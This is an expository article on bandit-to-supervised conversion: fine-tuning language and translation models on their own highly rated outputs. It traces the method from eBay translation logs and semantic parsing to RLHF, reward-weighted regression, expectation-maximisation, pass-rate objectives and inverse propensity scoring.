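# Bandit-to-supervised conversion: turning reward into a supervised training loss, from logged translations to RLHF

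## How can rated outputs become supervised training data?

Bandit-to-supervised conversion trains a text-generating model on its own past outputs. People or programs score the outputs, and only those with good scores go into an ordinary supervised training set, as if an expert had written them as the correct answers. Researchers in machine translation and semantic parsing (turning a question into a query that a database can run) named the method in 2018, and developers of large language models now repeat the same step with fresh outputs each time.

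One of the first cases came from the e-commerce site eBay, which machine-translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered the mouse over a Spanish title saw the English original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. They gave an average of 4.56 stars to a title for a USB car charger that began "Coche Cargador", which puts the Spanish words for "car charger" in English order. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked with 69,412 titles rated this way.

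Nobody can tell from the ratings whether the more natural "Cargador de coche" would have earned the missing half star, because no shopper ever saw it. This is bandit feedback, which gives a reward (here the stars) for the one output the user saw and no information about any other. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where a player learns only what the pulled lever paid. Such feedback is attractive because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) points out, a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one.

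A few more terms recur in this literature. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs $y$ given an input $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Language models build their outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

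The log consists of stored triples of input, output and reward, $(x_t, y_t, r_t)$, and the model that produced the outputs is the logging policy. At eBay the logging policy was an older translation system, not the one the researchers wanted to improve, so training on its outputs is off-policy. On-policy training would draw new translations from the current model, get them rated, update the model and repeat.

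Companies have good reason to work from a log, since they want to test a new version before customers see it and live feedback can be malicious or unrepresentative. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cite the chatbot Tay as a cautionary example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*.

### Why a whole output counts as one action

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. In text generation, each token can count as an action, with the text so far as the state, or the complete output can count as a single action.

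The case for treating the whole output as a single action is that no reward arrives between tokens and the next state is fully predictable. The shopper rates only the finished title. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) prefers the token view, but it also writes the learned reward as zero at every step before the last. Each new state is just the old text plus the new token. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the problem reduces to a bandit problem with only two states, the prompt and the finished response. In other reinforcement learning, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), implementations nearly always set it to 1 here for the same reasons.

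The bandit framing gives each output a single reward, so a title with one wrong word gets one mediocre rating, with no indication of which word is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this framing rules out spreading reward over the steps that earned it. Chan and colleagues try to restore some of this by dividing the final reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

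The single action also comes from an enormous set. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs 100 tokens long, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence count $30{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs, a number with 448 digits. A model can't try them all, as a player facing ten slot machines could. Even if a sentence had $10^{100}$ acceptable translations, a random string of 100 tokens would be one of them less than once in $10^{347}$ tries. Semantic parsing can be harder still, because sometimes only one query returns the right answer. A model that starts from random parameters would receive only zero rewards, which provide no information about how to improve.

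So supervised training has to come first. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained their models on human-written text, then let them gradually depart from it under a reinforcement-learning loss. Pre-training concentrates nearly all the probability on a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, and samples from that fraction are often good enough to earn some reward.

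In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) were pessimistic about how much reward could add to a pre-trained translator. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of about 30,700, starting from a real pre-trained translator's probabilities. Within 100,000 updates, reinforcement learning made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely moved even after a million updates. In their real translation system, about half of the best tokens that were not already in first place ranked fourth or lower. They suspected that the gains other researchers had reported owed little to the reward and came largely from a general increase in the probability of tokens that were already likely.

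A reply, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), tested that suspicion on a translator moving from one kind of text to another. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 20.35 to 22.62 with the plain method and to 24.53 when the experimenters subtracted the average reward. With a constant reward, which carries no information, the score stayed at 20.35, so the improvement there depended on the reward. But the earlier point about reach still holds, because sampling finds outputs that already have a fairly high probability under the pre-trained model. The conversion has the same limit, since a filter can keep only outputs that some model has produced.

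### Cross-entropy and policy gradient

Cross-entropy training is the standard supervised method. Given $n$ inputs with reference outputs $\bar y_t$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(\bar y_t \mid x_t)$$

which amounts to making the references as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning maximises something else, the average reward of the model's own outputs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the objective for language models as

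$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

A gradient can't pass through a shopper's star rating, but it doesn't need to, because $\theta$ affects the average reward $J$ only through the probabilities of the outputs. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of $J$ is the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own outputs, which we can estimate by sampling. This is the policy gradient, and its basic form is called REINFORCE.

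Most versions subtract a baseline $b$, a typical reward, from each reward. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one and so the extra term averages to zero. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy. When all rewards are positive, it also makes the update explicitly lower the probability of worse-than-typical samples.

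| | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the output | a reference $\bar y_t$ | a sample $y_t$ from the current model |
| Change in $\theta$, proportional to | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar y_t \mid x_t)$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (r_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$ |
| In words | make every reference more probable, all with equal weight | make better-than-typical samples more probable and worse-than-typical ones less probable, in proportion to the gap |

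The two updates share the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. They differ in where the output comes from and in the number that multiplies it.

### The conversion

Bandit-to-supervised conversion (B2S for short) takes its outputs from a log and its update from the cross-entropy column:

1. Collect a log of inputs, outputs and rewards.
2. Keep the set $K$ of entries whose reward reaches some threshold $c$, and discard the others.
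3. Train on the kept outputs by cross-entropy, as if they were references.

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{B2S}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t), \qquad K = \{t : r_t \ge c\}$$

Suppose three logged translations have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A policy-gradient update with a baseline of 0.5 would multiply their gradients by 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The conversion with a threshold of 0.8 multiplies them by 1, 0 and 0. After filtering, the rewards are no longer used, so an output just above the threshold counts as much as a perfect one, and the model never trains on the bad translation, even as an example of what to avoid. The advantage is that the engineer gets a plain dataset of inputs and outputs and can use existing supervised training code.

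The name "bandit-to-supervised conversion" dates from spring 2018, when it appeared in two papers co-authored by Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University. In their eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues used it for supervised tuning on translations that had received good feedback, and they called these translations "pseudo-references". One filter kept only titles with an average rating of five stars, 40,064 of the 69,412. A second filter used search data and kept a title if a shopper had clicked on it and it contained every word of the shopper's Spanish query.

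*Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) introduced the abbreviation B2S. The paper's parser turned questions about places into queries for the OpenStreetMap database. Few people can read such queries, so an interface translated each one into simple statements that a user could mark as right or wrong. The filter kept only the queries whose statements were all marked right. Lawrence and Riezler used the conversion as a simple baseline for their own methods. The conversion was surprisingly hard to beat on eBay's data.

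*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) had already used a similar name, "Supervised ↦ Bandit conversion", for the opposite process, which simulates logs for experiments. It has a logging policy guess the labels in a dataset where the correct ones are known, and records only each guess, its probability and how wrong it was. This deliberately discards information. The 2018 conversion cannot restore what is missing, and it treats a well-rated output as the correct one.

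The practice is older than its name. In *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017) put a parser online that answered questions about academic papers by writing queries in SQL, the common database language. Users saw each query's result and marked it correct or incorrect. Queries marked correct went straight into the training set. For those marked incorrect, a crowd worker who knew SQL wrote the right query, which was also added. Lawrence and Riezler describe this as a "bandit-to-supervision approach", though strictly only the use of queries marked correct matches the definition above. Correcting the others requires paying a person to write a true reference, an expense that learning from ratings is supposed to avoid.

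Cross-entropy training on any model outputs that have passed a reward test can be called "filtered fine-tuning". The loss does not depend on which model sampled the outputs or when, so they can come from an old log or from the current model.

### RLHF is a bandit problem too

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turned raw language models into assistants, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the standard recipe. First comes supervised fine-tuning, which is cross-entropy training on responses that people have written. Next, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response of each pair the higher score. In the last stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement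 learning maximises the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The usual algorithm for the last stage is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the training objective can improve from changing a token's probability too far in one round of updates.

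Ouyang and colleagues describe the environment for this last stage as a "bandit environment": it presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns one reward and ends the episode. PPO works token by token, and the KL penalty has a value at each token, but quality is judged only once, for the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues also list Lawrence and Riezler's parser among the earlier work that influenced this line of research. Cai goes further and finds no marked algorithmic difference between RLHF for large language models and the older translation systems that learned interactively from users.

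A shopper rates only the title on the screen, whereas a reward model can score any number of responses to the same prompt. So can a verifier, a program that checks an answer against the known solution or runs code through its tests. This is still a bandit problem, with one action and one reward, but feedback is no longer limited to a single output, which matters a good deal for the conversion. A verifier's reward is also more informative than a slot machine's payout. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 already marks the response as correct, whereas a gambler who wins on one machine still doesn't know whether the next one pays better. Even so, the number of possible actions is still huge.

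An engineer can sample several responses to a prompt, keep the best and train on it. Reward-ranked fine-tuning does this for language models, and Ahmadian and colleagues identify it as the bandit-to-supervised conversion from 2018.

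## What does a model learn when it is trained only on its successes?

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs for some prompt, and outputs B and D pass the reward test.

| Output | Probability when sampling | Passes | Probability after exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | yes | 0.857 |
| C | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | yes | 0.143 |

In a very large sample, 30% of the outputs are B and 5% are D, and the filter discards the other 65%. B therefore makes up 0.30/0.35, or 85.7%, of the kept outputs. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, so a model that fits the kept outputs exactly will produce B with probability 0.857 and D with probability 0.143.

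To state this generally, write $\pi_0$ for the policy that sampled the outputs and $p_0(x)$ for its pass rate on prompt $x$, the probability that one sample passes. Exact fitting gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)\,/\,p_0(x) & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a very large sample, the filtered loss for this prompt is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over $\pi_{\text{new}}$, which equals the entropy of $\pi_{\text{new}}$ plus the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{new}}$ to $\pi_\theta$. Training can't change the entropy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{new}}$.

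The new policy is the old one restricted to its successes and rescaled to sum to one. Its pass rate on this prompt rises from 0.35 to 1, but B remains six times as likely as D. If D is an elegant solution and B a clumsy one that happens to pass, the training does not shift the odds toward D. A policy that always gave D would earn just as much reward. But among all policies that always pass, the restricted one has the smallest KL divergence from the sampler, $-\log p_0(x)$, which is 1.05 here.

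A model that exactly fits the sampled outputs gives zero probability to any output missing from the sample, even one the sampler could have produced. Ten samples contain no copy of D about 60% of the time, and a model fitted to such a sample will never produce D again. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, add that policy-gradient methods face the same constraint.

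Real networks don't fit exactly. They share parameters across prompts, so training on a good answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. This is the main reason to train a network, since an engineer who only wanted good answers to the training prompts could store them in a table. The exact result therefore describes the target of the loss, which an actual run doesn't fully reach.

### Graded rewards and repeated rounds

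Star ratings and reward-model scores come in grades, which a threshold throws away. An engineer can instead multiply each output's loss by a non-negative weight $w(x,y)$, such as the reward itself. The same argument as before then gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

and the filter is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0.

Suppose the four outputs have rewards of 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8, which we use as weights. Multiplying each probability by its reward and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.60, 0.12 and 0.08, and the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If we sample from the new policy and weight by reward again, B's probability rises to 0.80 and the average reward to 0.90. After ten rounds, B has 98% of the probability. Each round multiplies the probabilities by the reward again, so $k$ rounds give $\pi_0 \, r^k$ (rescaled), which concentrates on whichever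 output has the highest reward.

With pass/fail rewards, the second round changes nothing in the exact result, because $1^k = 1$ and $0^k = 0$. Any benefit from repeating the filter must come from something the exact result leaves out. The first round may have fitted its data only partly, or the model may have improved on prompts where it used to fail every time. Repetition can also eliminate passing outputs by chance, which the formula doesn't account for. If the second round keeps only ten outputs, there is about a 21% chance that all of them are B and D disappears, even though D passed the test.

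In the exact case, weighting by reward never lowers the average reward. It changes the average from $\mathbb{E}[r]$ to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, where both expectations are over the old policy, and the new value is at least as large because a variance can't be negative. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind for Hinton's 1989 "relative payoff procedure". They stressed that it can hold even when the parameters change a lot in one update, whereas gradient methods depend on small steps. Peters and Schaal generalised the approach to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007), and "reward-weighted regression" is still the usual name for supervised training with rewards as weights.

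Rewards can be negative and these weights can't, so a common choice is $w = \exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This choice has a useful property. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that results from exact fitting:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take the KL-penalised objective from RLHF, with the sampler as the reference model. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

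$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So supervised training on exponentially weighted samples and RLHF have the same ideal policy. In the four-output example with $\beta = 0.2$, that policy gives B 90% of the probability. Repeating the procedure on fresh samples weakens the penalty, because two rounds with $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta/2$.

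Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) presented a closely related result in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. Their objective adds a bonus for entropy (spread-out probabilities) instead of RLHF's penalty for leaving a reference model. Its optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus, which is the formula above with a uniform $\pi_0$. They trained speech recognisers and translators, using the negative edit distance to a known correct output as the reward. This let them draw training outputs directly from the ideal distribution by making random edits to the correct output. The best results came from distributions so spread out that training rarely used the correct output. A bandit log contains no correct output to edit, so the only option is to reweight the outputs the logging policy produced.

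Norouzi and colleagues also pointed out that the two kinds of training still differ, because weighted cross-entropy minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ and reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Both divergences are zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$, but they can lead to different models when the network can't match $\pi^*$ exactly. The first is very large if the model almost never produces something that $\pi^*$ produces often, so cross-entropy tends to give a model that covers all the good outputs, even if it also produces some bad ones. The second is very large if the model often produces something that $\pi^*$ almost never does, so reinforcement learning can give a model that produces a few good outputs and drops the rest.

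### The expectation-maximisation view

Dayan and Hinton's proof maps their procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method from statistics for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. In our setting, the observed fact is that an attempt at prompt $x$ succeeded, and the missing part is which output the model gave. Each round of EM has two steps:

1. Expectation: given that the attempt succeeded, find the probability of each possible output under the current model. By Bayes' rule, this is the restricted policy, which we can call $q$. Sampling outputs and discarding the failures is a way of drawing from $q$.
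2. Maximisation: change $\theta$ to raise the average log-probability of outputs drawn from $q$. This is cross-entropy training on the kept outputs.

A round of filtered fine-tuning is therefore a round of EM, and EM's guarantee carries over. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the pass rate of the model with parameters $\theta$. Because the logarithm is a concave function,

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

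with equality at the parameters that produced the samples. If training raises the right-hand side by some amount, the left-hand side must rise by at least as much. The model doesn't have to fit the kept outputs perfectly, since any improvement in the loss is enough. Graded rewards between 0 and 1 fit into the same scheme if we treat each reward as the probability that its output counts as a success.

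But the guarantee assumes exact averages. A real training set contains a finite number of kept outputs, and a model can lower its loss by memorising them while its true pass rate falls. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts outside the training set.

### The first step and the steps after it

Before the first update, the model is identical to its sampler. With pass/fail rewards, the average of $r \log \pi_\theta$ over the sampled outputs then has the gradient

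$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the policy gradient without a baseline. The conversion's loss divides by the number of kept outputs, where a policy gradient divides by the number of sampled ones, but this only changes the length of the step.

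A baseline wouldn't change the expected step either. So on average, discarding the failures has the same effect at this point as explicitly lowering their probability, though with more noise. The failures become less likely in both cases, because probabilities sum to one and the successes become more likely.

This depends on the model training on its own outputs. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also writes supervised training on expert answers as a policy gradient, but this requires a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. An expert answer that the model would give once in a thousand attempts therefore gets a weight of 1,000. Gan and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and rote memorisation. When the model trains on its own samples, the factor cancels, because an answer with probability 0.001 appears only about once per thousand samples.

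The two methods diverge from the second step onwards. A policy gradient takes new samples from the updated model, while filtered training on a fixed set keeps using the old ones. The filtered training loss is then connected to the expected reward only through a lower bound.

To derive the bound, let $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$, the importance weight of an output. The expected reward on a prompt is the average of $u \cdot r$ over the sampler's outputs. For every positive $u$ it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Multiplying both sides by $r$ and averaging gives

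$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r\,(1 + \log u)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends on the sampler but not on $\theta$. With pass/fail rewards, the other term is the filtered objective, so lowering the filtered loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The rewards must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the argument would not hold if failures scored −1 instead of 0.

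Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give this derivation for language models and credit earlier work on robot learning. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state the bound without its constant. That version is true but uninformative, because log-probabilities are never positive and any non-negative reward exceeds them. The full bound is informative because it is exact at the start of training. Both papers point out that it loosens as the model moves away from the sampler.

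If a success becomes twice as likely as it was under the sampler, the true factor $u$ is 2 and the bound replaces it with $1 + \log 2 = 1.69$, which is 0.31 too low. If a success becomes a tenth as likely, $u$ is 0.1 and the bound replaces it with −1.30, which is 1.40 too low, although no output can contribute negative reward. The gap grows without limit as $u$ moves further from 1 in either direction.

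In the four-output example with pass/fail rewards, the restricted policy has an expected reward of 1 and a bound of 0.72. A policy that always gives B also has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity and its filtered loss is infinite, because it gives D zero probability. This penalty may be useful where variety matters, but it means that a lower filtered loss does not guarantee a higher reward. Drawing fresh samples from the updated model resets every ratio to 1 and makes the bound exact again. Importance-weighted versions of the loss can tighten the bound without resampling.

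### Easy prompts and hard prompts

With many prompts, the engineer also has to decide how many successes to keep from each. If an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.8 and a hard one 0.1, and the engineer samples 100 outputs for each, keeping every success puts about 80 outputs for the easy prompt and about 10 for the hard one into the training set. Keeping ten from each gives them equal shares.

These two rules optimise different things. For a single prompt with pass/fail rewards,

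$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ passes}\big]$$

so the average gradient over a prompt's successes is the gradient of the logarithm of its pass rate. If every prompt contributes the same number of successes, the first training step climbs the average log pass rate. If the engineer keeps every success, each prompt's contribution gets an extra factor of $p_\theta(x)$, which cancels the division, and the step climbs the plain average pass rate.

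A gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt in the plain average, but on the log scale it counts more on a hard prompt. Going from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.095 on the log scale, about eight times the 0.012 added by going from 0.80 to 0.81.

When a log has only one output per input, each input supplies either one success or none, so the number of successes per input can't be equalized. The 2018 conversion therefore initially optimizes the average reward. Best-of-K selection does use equal numbers, since it keeps one output for each prompt.

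Collecting the same number of successes for every prompt can take many samples. Each success takes 1.25 samples on average for the easy prompt and 10 for the hard one, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 needs 1,000. A rule that requires less sampling is to draw a fixed number $n$ of samples per prompt, average the gradient over those that pass, and skip the prompt if none do. Davis and Recht showed that this performs gradient ascent on a function of the pass rate that is close to the logarithm and gets closer as $n$ grows.

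*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same function in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The logarithm of the pass rate has the series expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Raising $\log p$ thus means raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3 and so on. With $n$ samples per prompt, the cheaper rule climbs the first $n$ terms of this series. At $n = 1$ it is ordinary reinforcement learning. More samples usually just make a gradient estimate less noisy, but here they also change what the model is learning to maximise. *RL2ML* (2026) extends the idea to a whole family of objectives between the average pass rate and its logarithm.

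### Is the logarithm the better objective?

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls the log pass rate the principled choice because ordinary classifiers maximise the log-probability of the correct label. It argues that people optimise the average pass rate only because they can't differentiate through sampling. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate, and they note that the analogy with classifiers is exact only if each prompt has a single correct answer. A sufficiently flexible model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under either objective, so the choice affects only how training gets there and what a limited model gives up.

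That makes it a question for experiments, and those in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* support the logarithm. The paper's method, MaxRL, adds a baseline to the fixed-$n$ rule to reduce noise. In one test, small models were trained to navigate a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, with 128. On a fixed set of school maths problems, RLOO and GRPO (a popular policy-gradient method that divides rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt) peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

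The largest models in these experiments had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on competition-style maths. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer when a perfect verifier checked them. MaxRL also uses failed outputs, through its baseline, so these results are evidence about how to weight prompts, not about whether to discard bad outputs.

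Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, connect the two objectives with a dial, $q$, that runs from 0 to 1. Their loss for a prompt with success probability $p$ uses the Tsallis logarithm, a generalised logarithm from physics:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

At $q = 0$ this is $1 - p$, the failure rate, and as $q$ approaches 1 it becomes $-\log p$. For a given prompt, the gradient points in the same direction for every $q$, but its size is that of the pass rate's gradient multiplied by a weight of $p^{-q}$. The table compares these weights for the easy and the hard prompt.

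| Method | Weight at pass rate 0.8 | Weight at pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every success ($q = 0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Lin and Ie's loss, $q = 0.5$ | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Lin and Ie's loss, $q = 0.75$ | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Average over successes among 8 samples | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| Equal number of successes per prompt ($q = 1$) | 1.25 | 10 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Unlike the other methods, GRPO uses a weight that rises again for very easy prompts. The weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time gets as much weight as one that it solves 1% of the time.

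The weights matter most when the model almost never succeeds. Under simplifying assumptions, Lin and Ie show that the pass rate $p$ grows at a speed proportional to $p^{2-q}$. Rising from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes 998 units of time at $q = 0$, about 18 at $q = 0.75$ and 6 at $q = 1$.

They tested this on three question-answering datasets with models given no instructions about the task or the answer format. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored zero on all three with GRPO and with every $q$ up to 0.5. On FinQA, a dataset about financial reports, it scored 30.5% at $q = 0.75$ and 21.9% at $q = 1$. The threshold varied between models, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen needed $q = 0.85$.

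A plain filter couldn't have made this escape, even with equal numbers per prompt, because it would have had no successes to keep. Lin and Ie had the correct answers, so they could compute the probability the model assigned to the right answer after each sampled piece of reasoning. That gives a small signal even when every attempt fails. A filter based only on pass or fail gives no signal until the first success, however heavily it would then weight that success.

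Heavy weighting also makes the model learn wrong answers in the data faster. When Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, the score at $q = 1$ fell from 21.9% to 15.6%, while at $q = 0.75$ it fell only from 30.5% to 29.6%. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the difference is large and in the direction their theory predicts. They interpret the usual training recipe in the same terms, with supervised fine-tuning ($q = 1$) first to get the model learning quickly, then reinforcement learning ($q = 0$), which is less easily misled by errors.

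The same trade-off applies to the choice between keeping every success and keeping an equal number for each prompt. Suppose the model can't solve a certain prompt, but the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. If the engineer keeps every success, 100 samples add one bad example to the training set on average. If the engineer samples until each prompt has ten accepted attempts, this prompt adds ten bad examples and makes up as much of the training set as any other prompt.

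## What other ways are there to learn from a log without exploration?

A company that offers machine translation normally shows each customer the translation its model considers most probable. It could explore by occasionally showing a less likely one to find out whether customers prefer it, but most of these trials would make the service worse. So the same sentence always gets the same translation, and the log contains no exploration. B2S does not correct for this. The Heidelberg researchers who named B2S also developed more elaborate methods that adapt standard statistical corrections to such logs.

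### What a log can't reveal

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) studies when a log from one policy is enough to evaluate another. If the old policy always chose action A and the new one always chooses B, the log is useless. The paper also proves that evaluation can fail even when every action appears often in the log.

Suppose there are two equally common inputs, 1 and 2. The old policy always answers input 1 with A, which earns 0, and input 2 with B, which earns 1. The new policy always answers input 1 with B and input 2 with A. The log contains neither of these pairs, so the new policy might always earn 0 or always earn 1. More data from the old policy would not show which, even though each action makes up half the log.

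The proof assumes that the old policy's choice depends on the input and that the rewards for one input tell us nothing about the rewards for the other. Langford and colleagues showed that even a deterministic log is enough if the choice does not depend on the input and each action appears often enough. An example is the log of a website that shows everyone advert A on Monday and advert B on Tuesday. The result doesn't apply to a translation system's log, because the system's output has to depend on the input.

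*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) shows that a series of deterministic policies can serve as exploration. If a search engine shows one advert for a query on the first day and another on the second, we can treat the choice as a coin toss, provided the mix of visitors stays the same. The method can badly underestimate the reward of a policy that chooses adverts the log rarely or never contains. The paper is mostly encouraging, although Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence also cite it as an impossibility result. Its negative remark, which it does not prove, concerns logging policies that both respond to the input and learn from earlier results.

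A translation system that stays the same for months offers little variation of this kind. But *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) suggests that the sentences themselves provide some. The same word occurs in many sentences, and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it. The log may therefore contain several translations of a word, with rewards for each, even though it has only one translation of each sentence. This violates the condition that rewards for one input carry no information about another. The explanation remains a conjecture, but in the paper's simulations deterministic logs worked about as well as logs of randomly sampled translations.

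### Inverse propensity scoring

When a log does contain exploration, the standard correction is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The propensity of an output is the probability with which the logging policy chose it, $\pi_0(y_t \mid x_t)$. IPS estimates the expected reward of a new policy by multiplying each logged reward by the importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

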